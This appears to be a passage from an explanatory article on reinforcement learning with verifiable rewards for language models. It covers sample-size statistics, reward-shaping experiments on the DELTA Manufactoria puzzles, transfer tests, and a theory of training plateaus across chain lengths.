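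That figure is weak evidence of new strategies. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, 16 samples have a 44% chance of missing it. At 1%, the chance is 85%. A strategy has a 95% chance of appearing only if the base model uses it in at least 17% of its answers. A second batch of 16 base answers would therefore also contain strategies missing from the first, and Cheng and colleagues do not measure how many.

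However, sixteen samples are enough to show a large change in preference. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 RL answers used binary search, a faster method. The base model's rate for binary search was probably below 17%, and the RL model's was around 69%. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changes in preference alone could produce both the gains and the losses in their table. Training favours strategies that work on the training problems, so performance on a new problem depends on whether those strategies also work there.

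### A puzzle language with nothing to reward

Sun and colleagues looked for a clearer case, in which the model starts with no successes. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented a small programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen it in pretraining.

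In the problem set studied most closely, a program must accept a robot if its tape contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red. The program reads one colour at a time from the front. In one failed attempt, the model wrote a program that rejected the robot at the first colour that did not fit, so it would wrongly reject blue-blue-red-red-red at the second blue. A correct program keeps track of how much of the sequence it has matched, and treats the second blue as the possible start of a new match.

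Sun and colleagues started with a 4-billion-parameter model that solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. They trained it on 742 puzzles, tested it on 100 others, and compared three ways of rewarding it.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail: the program must pass every test | No progress |
| Partial credit for the share of tests passed | Early progress that stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct |
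| Partial credit first, then pass or fail | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 steps after the switch, then a jump to nearly 100% |

Pass-or-fail reward did nothing on its own because the model learns nothing from a problem under GRPO when every attempt fails. Rewarding partial credit gave the model something to learn from, but a program can earn partial credit without being close to a solution. For instance, a program that rejects every robot passes all the tests where rejection is correct.

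Partial credit mattered because it made complete solutions just common enough for the pass-or-fail reward to reinforce. Each training step included 768 attempts, so if one program in 1,000 were correct, about half of the steps would contain a success.

Both the change of reward and persistence were necessary. Changing the reward is a change of regime because it alters the objective. It brought no visible benefit for about 450 steps, which is about 32 hours on 16 high-end chips at the speed Sun and colleagues report. A researcher who gave up after a day would have concluded that the method did not work. The experiment does not prove that pass-or-fail reward could never succeed alone, because a much longer run might have found a correct program by chance. The model was not in a Pareto trap, because its score was flat at zero, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

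Sun and colleagues saw similar jumps with a 14-billion-parameter model and on other sets of puzzles, but the recipe failed on puzzles that require adding colours to the front of the tape. Programs can remove colours only from the front and add them only at the end, so a solution has to cycle through the whole tape. Partial credit rose modestly on these puzzles, but no program was fully correct.

On puzzles about matching more complicated patterns, the 4-billion-parameter model reached a high success rate, which then collapsed when training continued.

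To test how far a new skill transfers, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that simulate objects bouncing inside moving or rotating containers. The training included six types of scene at the basic level.

| Test scenes | Programs fully correct after RL |
|---|---|
| Same types, basic level | 70–85% |
| Same types, easy level | 50–75% |
| Same types, medium level | 15–50% |
| Same types, hard level | Under 10% |
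| New combinations of the types | 60–70% |
| Scenes needing a different approach, such as perfectly repeating paths | Near zero |

After RL, the model could combine skills it had practised separately, which it could hardly do before, but it did not learn to find new kinds of solution. RL's gain on the puzzles was therefore qualitative but narrow.

### Plateaus between difficulty levels

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical theory of such plateaus in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. They study problems that require a chain of steps, where only the right final result is rewarded. Their small transformer can already carry out each kind of step but has to learn which one to apply next. They prove that RL can learn short chains, but that beyond a critical length the initial learning signal is exponentially weak. If the training problems vary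 in length, progress on shorter chains can make longer ones learnable.

The table below illustrates why the spacing of the lengths matters, assuming the model has the same chance of choosing correctly at every step.

| Chance of a correct choice at each step | 10-step chains solved | 20-step chains solved | 100-step chains solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | practically none |
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.003% |
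| 97% | 74% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |

If the training set contains chains of 10 and 20 steps, the model starts to solve the longer ones while it is still learning a lot from the shorter ones. If the chains are only 10 or 100 steps long, the model nearly masters the short ones before it earns regular reward on the long ones. Progress then slows to a plateau, and jumps once the model begins to solve the long chains. In grokking on modular arithmetic, by contrast, only the test score is flat.

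Huang and colleagues tested the idea by training a model to multiply numbers of different lengths. When the lengths were evenly spaced, the model improved steadily. When there were large gaps between lengths, performance on the longer numbers stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, or never improved. Filling in the missing lengths is a change of regime because it changes what the model trains on, but the theory also implies that some plateaus will end with more training alone.

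Problems differ in more than length, and DELTA shows that practice on problems of intermediate difficulty is not always enough. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with easier puzzles, first some basic ones and then one of two intermediate sets of similar difficulty. Practice at matching patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles, but practice at comparing numbers left the model stuck at a low score, probably because the method it learned was little help in finding sequences.

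*Primitives and Paths* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from synthetic experiments. Rewarding only final results helped a model only if it could already produce some complete solutions. Mastering the separate skills was not enough, but after the model was taught to combine them, it could produce complete solutions, and RL then brought large gains. The paper also finds that whether a problem appears solvable depends on how many attempts the researchers allow. A problem that looks impossible after 128 attempts may be solved within 100,000, so in some cases extra compute could supply the first success that Sun and colleagues obtained by changing the reward.
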